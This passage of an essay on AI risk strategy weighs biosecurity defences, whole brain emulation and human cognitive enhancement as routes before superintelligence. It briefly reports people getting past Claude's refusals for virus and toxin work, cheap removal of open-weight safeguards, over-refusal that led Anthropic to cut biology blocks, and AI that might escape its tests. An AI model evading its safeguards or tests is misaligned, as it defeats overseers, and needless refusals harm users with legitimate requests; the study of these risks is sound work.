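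That may be the nearer danger. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London told The Guardian that AI used in this way amplifies existing expertise, according to *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, an article by the Romanian outlet Digi24. The same article describes five cases, which Anthropic disclosed in September, in which researchers in unnamed countries tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins. Some got around Claude's refusals. Legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so the cases don't establish that anyone was trying to make a weapon.

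A company's safeguards also protect only the models it controls. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the research organization's work on AI and biotechnology, says her team found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are quite comparable in capability to the leading closed models. The team also found their safeguards easy and cheap to remove. Guerra stresses that getting information is one small step towards an attack, which would still require materials, a working biological agent and a way to release it. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports no public evidence that an AI agent, a system that can act by itself, has started a biological weapons project.

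The evidence supports the objection, since current AI probably makes some dangerous work easier, but nobody has measured how much it raises the chance of a catastrophe. A tenfold increase would be a strong reason to leave the dangerous interval quickly, if superintelligence reliably ended it, and an equally strong reason to put defences in place before AI improves further. Slowing the leading companies would not remove the risk from models that people have already downloaded.

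### Defences that could come first

Biology is a good test of differential technological development because many of the protective technologies are already known. In 2002, Bostrom asked for faster work on vaccines, sensors and protective gear. Ord's favourite recent examples are metagenomic sequencing and cleaner indoor air.

Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample and compares it with databases of known organisms. A doctor could use it on a patient with an unexplained illness. Public health agencies could also test waste water or the air in airports for unfamiliar sequences that become exponentially more common, and might detect a new pathogen before anybody had symptoms.

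Air filters and germicidal ultraviolet light would reduce the spread of airborne diseases inside buildings, even before anyone noticed an outbreak. Ord was struck that Covid spread so little on aircraft, which he attributes largely to their ventilation and filters. These technologies work against many pathogens, including engineered ones, and require little effort from the public. They would also reduce colds and flu, so a city that installed them would benefit even if no attack ever came. Ord adds that research on them systematically helps defence rather than offence, unlike much other research in biology.

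Other defences make an attack harder to prepare. RAND proposes restricting access to dangerous information, screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, monitoring for misuse, and getting better at responding to attacks and identifying attackers. These measures are meant to obstruct an attacker at every stage, since an attacker can probably get round any single one. The United States recently imposed rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which biosecurity experts praised with reservations, according to a Science article listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

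AI can speed up the defence too. The United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to support drug and vaccine discovery and to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Hindustan Times reports £100 million in government funding for the lab and commitments of up to £200 million more from OpenAI and Anthropic. But a strict limit on biological uses of AI would slow some of this work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too many harmless requests. Anthropic still barred dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

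Getting the defences first will be difficult because they take longer to spread than AI does. People can download a new model in hours, while ventilation has to be installed one building at a time and a vaccine needs trials and factories. Governments have also been slow to fund them. Ord says that Covid didn't produce even the short burst of spending against future pandemics that many people in biosecurity had expected, and that spending was disappointingly weak in the United Kingdom and worse in the United States.

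If defences arrived in time, they would weaken the case for rushing to superintelligence. If they removed nine-tenths of an evenly spread 1 in 30 risk, getting superintelligence ten years sooner would avoid a biological risk of only about 0.03%. An AI risk that rose from 10% to 10.1% as a result would more than cancel that benefit.

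## Brain emulation before artificial intelligence

Unlike nanotechnology and synthetic biology, whole brain emulation is a route to machine intelligence. An emulation would start with a human mind, which its owner could copy like any other file and run faster as computers improved. Some people therefore hope that emulations will arrive before AI built from scratch, so that the first powerful machine minds are at least human.

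Bostrom took this hope seriously in *Superintelligence* but did not endorse it. Research on emulation might produce a more dangerous kind of AI along the way. Even if the research succeeded, somebody would probably still build AI afterwards.

### How to copy a brain

After FHI's 2007 workshop, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) set out a roadmap for the technology, dividing the work into scanning, translation and simulation.

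To scan a brain, a laboratory would chemically preserve it, cut it up and image every piece. Workshop participants thought the images would need a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres (billionths of a metre), because the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across.

Translation turns the images into a model. Software would line up the slices, trace each neuron from one slice to the next, find the synapses where neurons connect, and estimate how each part behaves. A computer would then run the simulation by updating the state of every part many times a second. It would also have to simulate a body and some surroundings, since people deprived of sensation and movement develop mental problems within days.

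Sandberg and Bostrom's central hypothesis is that copying a brain doesn't require understanding how it produces intelligence. A programmer can run an old game on a new computer by reproducing the behaviour of the old chip, without knowing how the game works. Similarly, a complete list of the brain's parts and the rules for how each one changes might be enough to emulate it. Emulation is feasible only if there is some scale below which the brain's details don't matter.

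The computing power required depends heavily on where that scale lies. A model of the electrical activity inside neurons, for example, has 10¹⁵ compartments, and a computer would update each one 10,000 times a second at about 1,000 operations per update. That comes to 10²² operations a second. Sandberg and Bostrom made similar estimates for other levels of detail:

| What the model represents | Storage (terabytes) | Operations per second | Earliest year a $1 million supercomputer could run it |
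|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ | 2008 |
| Individual neurons and when they fire | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019 |
| Electrical activity inside neurons | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033 |
| Chemical concentrations as well | 1 million | 10²⁵ | 2044 |
| Single molecules | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2111 |

Most workshop participants expected the answer to lie between the second row and the fourth, a ten-million-fold range in computing power. The dates assume that computers keep improving at the rate of the preceding decades. A $1 billion project could reach each level about eleven years earlier. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if electrical activity is enough, human emulation should be possible before 2050. Sandberg (2014) ran many randomly varied scenarios in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* and found a significant chance of emulation before 2064, if it is feasible.

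The roadmap also matters for safety, because the chance of a surprise depends on which capability arrives last. If computing power arrives last, researchers will emulate a mouse about a decade before a human, which will give society some warning. If the last obstacle is scanning resolution, image interpretation or knowledge of how neurons behave, powerful computers will already be available when researchers overcome it, so emulation could progress from simple animals to humans quite suddenly.

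### Why emulations might be safer than AI

Bostrom considered three possible advantages of emulations, which *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to this part of his book, summarizes along with his replies.

People have long experience of human minds, so they might be able to predict what an emulation can do and what it wants. Bostrom replies that this experience covers only ordinary people and is a much poorer guide to an emulation that somebody has edited to be cleverer or more obedient. He adds that an AI, unlike the brain, could be designed from the start to be understandable.

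That last point is weaker now that developers train AI systems instead of designing them. Even so, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo written with the help of an AI system, argues that researchers can see far more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person. An emulation would also be software, so its owners could record everything that happened in it. But that record would be of limited use to people who had copied the brain without understanding it.

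The second hope is that emulations would inherit human values. Bostrom points out that an emulation might need to be more accurate to preserve somebody's values than to do useful work. In Sandberg and Bostrom's list of milestones, an emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and learning one stage before it resembles a particular person. A company could start selling emulated labour at the earlier stage, before it had any reason to think that the emulation shared the donor's values.

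Small errors might matter a great deal. The memo notes that antidepressants change how people process emotion, that sedatives impair memory, and that a difference of one amino acid in a single enzyme measurably affects how people think. A slightly wrong model of how synapses change could therefore produce someone who is in effect drunk or insane. At a 2019 workshop summarized in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019), the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn raised the possibility of highly capable emulations that are not quite human, and asked what would happen if an emulation gained an advantage by giving up part of its humanity.

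Even a perfect copy of a human brain would have human faults. Bostrom remarks that people are often not very nice, and it is unclear that human nature is a good template for a much more powerful mind. Choosing the donor carefully would help, but nobody has observed how a decent person behaves once there are a thousand copies of them.

The last of the three advantages is a slower takeoff. Emulations might need so much computing power that only a few could run at first, and they might be faster and more numerous than people without being qualitatively smarter. Bostrom was not convinced that the takeoff would be slower. He also thought that a slow takeoff, while giving people more time to keep control, would make it more likely that many competing powers emerge instead of a singleton, and he considered that outcome bad on balance. *Superintelligence 27* adds a reason to expect abrupt progress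 from emulation, which is that a scan that is almost good enough may be worth little, while a slightly better one yields a working mind.

### AI that borrows from the brain

Bostrom expects the technology to allow a crude emulation, with a distorted, roughly human mind, before it allows a faithful one. He expects the research to spill over into neuromorphic AI even earlier. For example, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested in 2008 that if researchers learned to simulate the cortex's small circuits and their learning rules efficiently, they might use the simulation as a general learning system.

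Such a system could have much of the brain's ability to learn without the character of any particular person, so it would lack the familiarity of an emulation. It might also contain borrowed parts that its makers did not fully understand, which would make it less transparent than a carefully designed AI.

Sandberg later played down the risk. At the 2019 workshop, he and Randal Koene, the founder of the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes emulation, concluded that emulation research would not necessarily help AI very much. AI developers want the brain's algorithms, while emulation mainly requires knowledge of how individual neurons work.

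Their argument assumes that people can copy a brain without understanding it. The 2008 roadmap had already qualified this assumption, because researchers need some theory to decide which data matter and to tell whether an emulation is working. They may also use machine learning to fill the gaps that scans leave. If they train the missing parts until the whole system performs well, they are selecting for ability, and the result may not resemble the scanned brain. A project that takes many such shortcuts starts to look like an ordinary AI project with some unusual components.

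### The second transition

Even if faithful emulations arrive first, somebody may still build AI, and the emulations could speed up that work. Humanity would then face two dangerous transitions instead of one.

Bostrom gives several reasons why the transition to AI might be easier after emulation:

- Emulations would already be numerous and fast, so a new AI would have less of an advantage over everyone else.
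- It is probably easier to control a mind that differs less from your own.
- Emulations that were smarter than people could do better work on the control problem, much as enhanced humans might.
- The group that developed emulation first would extend its lead over its rivals, and could then build AI without having to hurry.

He concludes that emulation would probably reduce the risk of the first transition, but that it is unclear whether it would reduce the total.

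Suppose, for illustration, that going directly to AI carries a 30% risk of existential catastrophe and that the transition to emulations carries 15%. If the later transition to AI still carried 30%, the total risk of going through emulation would be 1 − 0.85 × 0.70, or 40.5%. Emulation first is safer only if 0.85 × (1 − *r*) > 0.70, where *r* is the risk of the later transition to AI. That means *r* must be below about 17.6%, so the emulations would have to reduce the risk from AI by a little over 40%.

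Neuromorphic AI raises the bar further. Say that a push for emulation has a 40% chance of yielding neuromorphic AI instead, with a risk of 40%. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.85 × (1 − *r*), which exceeds 70% only if *r* is below about 9.8%. With the other figures unchanged, the threshold depends on the chance of getting neuromorphic AI:

| Chance that the push yields neuromorphic AI | The push lowers total risk only if the second transition carries less than |
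|---|---|
| 0% | 17.6% |
| 20% | 14.7% |
| 40% | 9.8% |
| 50% | 5.9% |
| 60% | Cannot lower it |

In the last row, promoting emulation could at best leave the overall risk unchanged, and only if the emulations made AI perfectly safe. This result depends on assuming that neuromorphic AI is more dangerous than the AI that would otherwise have come first. If both had a 30% risk, the threshold would stay at 17.6% however often the push led to neuromorphic AI instead of emulation.

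Bostrom thought the case for promoting emulation was stronger for someone who is pessimistic about humans solving the control problem and not very worried about neuromorphic AI, a second transition or a world of many competing powers. It was also stronger for someone who wants superintelligence to arrive neither very early nor very late. He thought the case was stronger still if emulation and AI would otherwise arrive at about the same time, because a modest push could then change the order.

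These conditions are in tension. Someone who doubts that humans can solve the control problem should also worry about neuromorphic AI, which humans would have to control without help from emulations. To favor developing emulation first, that person would have to believe both that AI is very hard to make safe and that emulation research can avoid producing neuromorphic AI by accident.

### Emulations as safety researchers

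Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman made a more hopeful case for taking a detour through emulation. This was not FHI work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a separate organization that studies AI safety, published the talk in which Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, presented their ideas. The view was already popular in their circle. An informal poll at a 2009 workshop had found that the vast majority of participants thought emulation would be a safer way into AGI, according to Salamon (2011), in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*

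Salamon accepts that a world with emulations would not be stable, because if human researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers can design it faster. She proposes using the time between the first emulations and AGI to make AGI safe. Suppose the leading project is four years ahead of its rivals, as she says the United States was with the nuclear bomb. If it obtains emulations that run a thousand times faster than a person, those four years give it four thousand years of thinking time to work on safety.

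Emulations would also be easier to check than human staff. A project could test one repeatedly, restart it from a saved copy and confine it to a narrow role. Faster hardware would speed up the emulations as well as AI progress, so the progress would seem no faster to them. This would help them keep track of their own experiments.

The benefit of a long lead depends on how fast the emulations run, and the 2026 memo estimates that early ones could run at no more than about five times human speed. The processors would have to update the whole emulation for every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, and at ten times human speed the calculations alone would take longer than the available time. At five times human speed, a four-year lead would give the emulations only twenty years of thinking time.

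Emulations that think a thousand times faster than people would not do research a thousand times faster either, because they would still have to wait for experiments. A month-long training run would seem to them to last more than eighty years. The extra thinking time is therefore most valuable for safety work that needs few experiments, and nobody knows how much of the control problem is work of that kind.

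Salamon was least certain that anyone could make emulation come first. Emulation needs better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and all three would also speed up brain-like AI. She thought neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck and that more funding could help there. But it is also the input most likely to reveal how the brain learns.

### Computer security and open research

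An emulation transition could be dangerous even if no AI followed it. In work that Sandberg did with the computer scientist Peter Eckersley, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that the danger probably depends on the order in which the preceding research happens. They think that earlier is broadly safer, because slower processors would make the effects of emulation more gradual. (The same reasoning appears in arguments for earlier AI as a way to avoid a sharp takeoff.)

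They also suggest, less confidently, that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them may be safer, because the first population of emulations would then be larger. Presumably emulations of many different people could start running at about the same time, which would make it harder for copies of one person to dominate. This order would also give AI developers fewer of the brain's algorithms. However, Sandberg and Bostrom had associated this order, among others, with a sudden breakthrough, so the world might get less warning.

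Much of the risk of conflict depends on who controls the computers. Emulations would need computing time roughly as people need food and land. If owners can enforce their rights to it, a group of emulations that wants to grow has to buy or rent more machines. If computing time is easy to steal, the group that is best at breaking into computers can make the most copies of itself and use them to break into more. A government that expected a rival to do this would have a reason to attack first. Eckersley and Sandberg therefore judge that emulation would be comparatively safe if computers are secure, and more likely to destabilize relations between states if they are not.

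They argue that open research and open-source software would make brain emulation safer if the computers that run emulations can be kept secure, but may make it more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They tentatively favour openness because they found some arguments that good security is achievable, though the poor response to large cyberattacks that Peterson and colleagues described is a reason for doubt. Open publication would also make neuromorphic AI more likely, since AI companies could use the results as soon as they appeared.

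### Whether testing would wrong an emulation

An emulation enough like a person to be trusted might also be able to suffer. The question would come up long before anyone emulated a human, because researchers would start with animals. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, considers the moral status of emulated animals uncertain and proposes judging their treatment by analogy with that of real animals. Under this proposal, a laboratory could not ignore apparent pain in an emulated mouse just because the mouse was software.

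The treatment that would make human emulations safe would be monstrous if anyone did it to a person. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company tricks her into believing she has escaped, to see what she will do. It erases her memories, alters her brain whenever she makes a choice it dislikes, and uses fear to stop unwanted thoughts. It often returns her to an earlier state in which she works well, and she may believe she has just come back from a nice holiday. Copies of her go through billions of subjective years of testing before the company releases her.

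Bradley and Saad identify ten ways in which such a process is likely to wrong Emma. They conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning minds like hers, and that people should resolve the ethical problems before doing so. They do not claim that ethical alignment is impossible.

The objection challenges a central part of Salamon's proposal, its reliance on repeated tests and restarts. She acknowledged that moral objections might prevent these and compared the arrangement to a panopticon, a prison in which guards can watch every inmate. The donor's consent would not solve the problem, because the copy might change its mind after waking up in the laboratory. Without the tests, emulations could still think quickly and coordinate well, but their makers would have much less reason to trust them.

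This is a reason against developing brain emulation before AI only if AI would not raise the same problem. Bradley and Saad think it might, and they also apply their argument to advanced successors of today's language models. But the moral status of such systems is much less certain than that of an accurate copy of a human brain.

### Where emulation stands in 2026

Neuroscientists mapped the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986 but still have no faithful emulation of it. According to the 2026 memo, the most advanced attempt, BAAIWorm, reproduces basic movements but cannot learn and does not represent any individual worm. Researchers completed a connectome, or wiring diagram, of the adult fruit fly in 2024. More recently, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete connectome of a male fruit fly and preliminary data combining the wiring and activity of a single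 zebrafish larva's brain.

Emulating a mammal's brain is still far off. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a medical research foundation, that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million. Having people check the traced neurons would have added $7–21 billion, although AI is rapidly reducing that work.

Schons also led *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the closest thing to a new edition of the 2008 roadmap. It estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the goals of brain emulation. The key findings, published as *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), identify experimental data as the main bottleneck, ahead of hardware and algorithms. A faithful model of the brain of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly or a bee, may be possible within the decade,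 at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human brain emulation a few decades away.

The finding about data matters for safety because Sandberg and Bostrom would expect a more sudden breakthrough if knowledge of neurons is the last requirement to be met. In 2008 they had thought that computing power, together with funding for large scanning facilities, was most likely to hold emulation back. Expensive hardware could still slow progress after the breakthrough. The memo's author estimates that one emulation running at human speed would occupy about 20,000 high-end AI chips and cost $40,000 an hour. If each emulation needs that many chips, all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run only about 2,000 emulations.

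Emulation therefore looks very unlikely to come before AGI by default. The memo predicts AGI within twenty years, and probably within five to ten. It estimates that even with AGI's help, a first human emulation would take at least six months and more likely over a year, because brain tissue needs weeks of chemical preparation and researchers would want to test the method on mice first. These are one person's rough estimates, but they support the same conclusion as the Allen Institute's. Bostrom's condition that emulation and AI be due at about the same time no longer seems to hold.

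### Whether the research does more harm than good

Some critics now argue that emulation research is harmful on balance, even though a finished emulation would be very valuable. An emulation offers its safety benefits only when it is nearly complete and faithfully human. Long before then, researchers will have worked out parts of how the brain learns, which AI developers can use straight away. A half-finished project would therefore advance AI without making it safer. Secrecy is unlikely to keep these findings from AI developers, since the work would take many people many years.

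Such results already have a market. The start-up Flourish, which develops AI models inspired by the brain, has raised $500 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). That is more than ten times the memo's estimate of the world's annual spending on emulation.

Suppose that a push for emulation has a 2% chance of getting it before AI, and that the second transition would then carry a risk of only 5%. Using the earlier figures, the chance of a good outcome if emulation comes first is 0.85 × 0.95, or about 81%, compared with 70% for going directly to AI, so the push raises the overall chance by about 0.2 percentage points. If the push also has a 10% chance of yielding neuromorphic AI, with a 40% risk instead of 30%, that lowers the overall chance by a full percentage point. On these numbers, the push is worthwhile only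 if it is at least about as likely to get emulation first as to yield neuromorphic AI.

The 10% figure is the weakest part of the argument. AI has borrowed fairly little from neuroscience so far, and by the memo's estimate, spending $100 million on emulation would bring AI forward by only about a day. The critics can reply that emulation research has contributed little to AI because it has had little success, and that a project close to its goal would contribute much more. Both could be right, in which case today's small projects do little harm but a well-funded crash programme could do a lot. Mapping brains is probably the safest part to fund, because a wiring diagram reveals less about how the brain learns than a working model of synaptic change does.

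The memo also rejects most emulation funding, but on the grounds that it would achieve very little. In the most favourable scenario, governments halt AI development for long enough to build emulations first. Funding then helps only if the halt would otherwise have collapsed just before the emulations were ready. If emulations take *T* months to build, the halt has a chance *h* of collapsing each month and the funding saves *d* months, the chance that the funding makes the difference is roughly *d* × *h* × e^(−*hT*). This chance is greatest when *h* is 1/*T*. For a twelve-month project and a saving of 0.3 months, the maximum is about 0.9%, which the memo lowers to 0.3% because the timing is unlikely to be ideal.

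The author estimates a 1% chance that such a halt happens and emulations would be useful, and assumes that having them in time would then cut existential risk by ten percentage points. On those figures, spending $100 million now would reduce existential risk by about three in a million.

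## Smarter humans before smarter machines

One advantage Bostrom saw in emulations was that they might be smarter than ordinary people by the time anybody built AI. Biological cognitive enhancement, which raises people's intellectual ability by methods such as choosing embryos by their genes, could bring the same advantage without copying a brain. In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom tentatively concludes that enhancement is desirable, at least with respect to the risks from AI. He expected the most powerful minds to be machines eventually, so he valued enhancement mainly for producing people who could better handle their arrival.

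Smarter people are more likely to solve the control problem, but they are also likely to build AI sooner. Bostrom accepts both points, so his argument depends on enhancement helping safety more than it hastens the danger.

### Faster history and abler people

Cognitive enhancement would speed up science and technology, which would make AI arrive sooner. It would also put more capable people in charge when AI arrives. These effects are easy to confuse, but only the second is clearly good.

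If enhancement doubled the rate of all intellectual work, safety researchers might have fifteen years before AI arrived instead of thirty, but they would do thirty years' work in that time. Bostrom regards this kind of acceleration as roughly neutral for problems that people can solve by thinking.

Acceleration does harm when people can only learn from experience. Bostrom imagines a future weapon that would give every later war a one-in-ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Countries could best prepare by ending war, as the members of the European Union have done among themselves. That might take generations of building institutions, or the shock of smaller wars. Unless smarter people learned this lesson much faster, enhancement would just bring the weapon sooner.

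He thinks the control problem is different, because nobody can practise on a real takeoff and there are few useful historical precedents. The outcome depends on how much progress people have made on the control problem by the time a takeoff begins, and on how well they can apply that progress and improvise whatever is missing. The length of the wait may not matter much in itself. Enhancement obviously helps people apply what they have learned, but it increases their progress by takeoff only if it speeds up safety research more than AI research.

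### Why safety might gain more than AI

Bostrom expects cognitive enhancement to help with the control problem more than with AI development, mainly because solving the control problem depends more on foresight and theoretical insight. AI developers can build a system, watch it fail and try again, whereas the people responsible for controlling a superintelligence may have to get it right the first time. Enhanced people, like fast emulations, would still have to wait for experimental results, so enhancement should help less in a field that depends on experiments.

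Suppose that enhancement makes thinking twice as fast but leaves experiments unchanged. If thinking takes up a share *f* of the time in a field, the whole field speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*/2). Suppose also that AI would otherwise arrive in thirty years. These invented figures show how the result depends on the two fields:

| Share of AI research that is thinking | Share of safety research that is thinking | Years until AI | Safety progress by then, compared with no enhancement |
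|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 22.5 | 36% more |
| 50% | 50% | 22.5 | The same |
| 90% | 90% | 16.5 | The same |
| 90% | 50% | 16.5 | 27% less |

In the first row, AI arrives seven and a half years early, but the world is still better prepared. In the last row, the asymmetry is reversed, and enhancement does harm.

Bostrom also argues that smarter people and societies are more likely to see why the control problem matters. This could have a larger effect than anything in the table. If 1% of AI researchers work on safety, and enhancement leads another 1% to join them, safety research would go roughly twice as fast, even if nobody thought any faster.

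Carl Shulman suggested that enhancement might also make AI development depend more on the designers' understanding and less on hardware and accumulated knowledge. An AI whose makers understand it should be easier to control. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought this was probably right but doubted the effect would be big enough to change the outcome.

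The asymmetry looks weaker now than it did in 2014, partly because of Bostrom's own later work. In the main models of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026), safety research goes fastest just after AGI becomes available, because researchers can then run the real system under constraints, study how it fails and use it to help with the work. If most of the progress comes from this kind of experimental research, clever theorists have less of an advantage. Some asymmetry remains, because somebody still has to judge whether a system that behaves well in tests will behave well when it is powerful enough to escape them, and no experiment can settle that safely.

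AI research has also changed in a way that helps Bostrom's argument. Developers now spend much of their effort on large training runs, which need expensive computers and take weeks or months. Doubling human thinking speed would not double the supply of chips. So both fields are now heavily experimental, and it is hard to say which one enhancement would speed up more.

### If enhancement mainly brings AI sooner

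In 2013 Muehlhauser leaned towards thinking that enhancement would make things worse. He expected people to adopt any powerful method widely, which would speed up economic growth and science in general. He suspected that a slower-growing world had a better chance of making AI safe.

He relied largely on an argument by MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* ("FAI" means "friendly AI", or AI that is safe and beneficial). Yudkowsky accepts that economic growth would be excellent if technology just improved steadily, but he worries that it helps the wrong kind of AI research. Safety depends on insights that build on one another, so a thousand researchers can't do in one year what ten would do in a hundred. But people can assemble an unsafe AI from many separate pieces, which a thousand researchers can work on at once.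 According to the summary in *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a post about his argument, he also expected unsafe AI to benefit more from computing power. The debate that followed led Yudkowsky to question his conclusion, but not to reject it.

If Yudkowsky's argument is right, it counts against enhancement less than Muehlhauser thought. Growth pays for more researchers and more computers. Enhancement makes each researcher better at following a long chain of insights, which is what Yudkowsky thought safety research needed. The same premise can therefore support both slower growth and smarter people. Enhancement would still do harm by speeding up growth if it became common, so its effect depends on who receives it. A few hundred exceptional researchers would hardly change the growth rate of the world economy, but a hundred million might.

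Muehlhauser thought the technology probably couldn't be reserved for safety researchers. He could imagine one exception, a method with roughly a 10% chance of causing cancer, a risk that only people devoted to safety work would accept.

He also doubted that safety needed geniuses. He thought that people with IQs between 130 and 170 could solve the problem in 50 to 150 years, if they worked on the right questions and were not racing against people building unsafe AI. One reply is that a team's ability to solve the problem eventually matters less than whether it is right when it believes it has done so, since there may be no second attempt. A smarter team should miss fewer of its own mistakes. The estimate also assumes that there is no race, which is not the case in 2026.

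### Intelligence without wisdom

Muehlhauser thought that if people failed to make AI safe, it would probably be because they lacked rationality and philosophical skill. He was not confident that either improves predictably above an IQ of about 140. He knew very intelligent people who would have welcomed an AI that maximized a mathematical measure of complexity, whatever happened to everyone else.

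Bostrom's claim that smarter people will see the danger faces a serious problem. Many of the people building advanced AI are exceptionally able and have said publicly that it could be catastrophic, but they keep building it. They often explain that a less careful rival would otherwise build it first. A higher IQ would not obviously lead them to reject that reasoning, because each of them may be right about what the others will do.

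Some supporters of enhancement partly accept the point. *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see*, a supporter's list of projects worth funding, includes wisdom, empathy and sanity among the abilities worth increasing. But it makes IQ the main goal for most practical purposes, because IQ is much easier to measure and therefore to raise. A real programme would probably do the same, and could then raise intelligence long before anyone knew how to raise wisdom.

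*HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), another supporter's essay on human intelligence amplification (HIA), offers a more hopeful account of why clever people build dangerous things. The writer suspects that some of them had traumatic childhoods, stifled at school and bullied, and that a society used to very bright children would treat them better and produce fewer people who want to build AGI. The essay gives no data for this, and its writer says the share of AGI researchers affected could be 4% or 40%. The idea is therefore a conjecture to investigate and only weak support for the argument.

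### Races between enhanced groups

If enhancement is valuable, rival countries and companies will want it too. *Superintelligence* includes a simple model of an AI race that helps show what might follow. Each team has some level of ability and loses speed by taking precautions, and the fastest team builds the first superintelligence. If the teams are equally able, whichever takes the fewest precautions wins, so they all end up taking none. As differences in ability matter more, skipping precautions is less likely to change who wins, and the risk falls.

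In this model, enhancement reduces the danger if it gives one careful team a large lead. It doesn't change the race if every team becomes more capable by the same amount, and it increases the danger if it helps slower teams catch up or allows more teams to compete. The model assumes that teams differ only in ability, luck and caution, so it leaves out the possibility that smarter governments would be better at negotiating an end to the race. Bostrom hoped that progress in human reasoning would make coordination easier, but that hope depends as much on wisdom as on intelligence.

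Enhancement also has risks. Bostrom lists biomedical enhancement tools among the technologies that would be dangerous to develop. The case against enhancement in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of the book, is that enhancement is itself a path to superintelligence. This objection seems weak as long as the enhanced people remain biological, since they would mature slowly and could not copy themselves. If enhancement carried a 1% risk of existential catastrophe and AI a 30% risk, enhancement would only have to bring the AI risk below about 29.3% to be worthwhile. Brain emulation would have to reduce the AI risk by much more, because it would create a new kind of powerful machine mind.

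### Halting AI while enhanced people grow up

Most of these objections assume that AI research continues while people become smarter. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, want to stop that research. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better AI algorithms. They hope genetically enhanced people will eventually make the transition to superintelligence safe.

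Bostrom compares a shorter wait with smarter people to a longer wait with ordinary people, and he needs the foresight asymmetry to prefer the shorter wait. Yudkowsky and Soares need hardly any asymmetry, because if the ban holds, AI research stops and any progress that enhanced people make on safety is a gain. But the ban would have to bind the enhanced people too. Someone much smarter than today's researchers might find a way to build advanced AI with far fewer computers, which would make a secret project easier to hide. The asymmetry would then matter again, because inspectors would have to detect such projects.

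In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a supplement on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say it is entirely reasonable to fear that an enhanced group might try to seize power. They also expect the usual difficulties of getting people to act for others instead of themselves, with much more at stake. They think these problems are tractable if the people are visibly altruistic from the start, their intelligence rises only slowly, and they work in a well-designed institution with good incentives.

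The argument for preferring this to AI is that enhanced humans would have human drives, which other humans have long practice at judging and restraining. Yudkowsky and Soares regard that as hard but much more feasible than controlling an AI whose mind nobody understands. Bostrom's doubts about emulations also apply here, since a person who seems kind may behave differently when offered great power. Even so, an enhanced person's mind would still be familiar, especially if the increase is modest. Checking for altruism would be much harder, because the candidates for genetic enhancement would be embryos when the programme chose them. "Visibly altruistic" could describe their parents or the adults the institution later hired, but not the candidates when they were enhanced.

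A second page on the website, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, invites people with relevant expertise in biotechnology to get in touch. It adds that if many more very smart people were speeding up science and medicine, there would be much less reason to rush to superhuman AI, since humanity could get many of the benefits without it. This is a reasonable reply to people who want AI for its cures, but a weaker one to companies that want to sell AI or governments that want an advantage over their rivals. Faster science would also bring other dangerous technologies closer.

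Supporters write mostly about how to make humans smarter. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* appeals for money and for young or expert researchers in reproductive biology and brain-computer interfaces. Its summary table comes with an emphatic warning that the writer made up the numbers. Rough guesses are reasonable at an early stage, but a government could hardly plan the length of a ban around them.

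The length matters a great deal. A person enhanced as an embryo would need something like 25 years to become a researcher. If "slowly" means watching one generation grow up before enhancing the next one further, the ban might have to last 50 years. Suppose that each year there is some fixed chance that the ban collapses:

| Yearly chance of collapse | Chance of lasting 25 years | Chance of lasting 50 years |
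|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 61% |
| 2% | 60% | 36% |
| 5% | 28% | 8% |

The condition meant to keep the enhanced people safe therefore makes it much less likely that they arrive in time. If the ban collapsed after computers had gone on improving, and no enhanced researchers were ready, the world could be worse off than it was before the ban. But a ban that could last a century might make enhancement unnecessary, since Muehlhauser thought ordinary researchers could then succeed on their own. Enhancement is most useful if a ban can last several decades but not much longer.

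Methods that work on adults would shorten the wait and let an institution choose people with a known record. They would also fit Bostrom's original argument better, because they could produce more capable researchers without a long halt. But it is unclear whether any such method would be strong enough.

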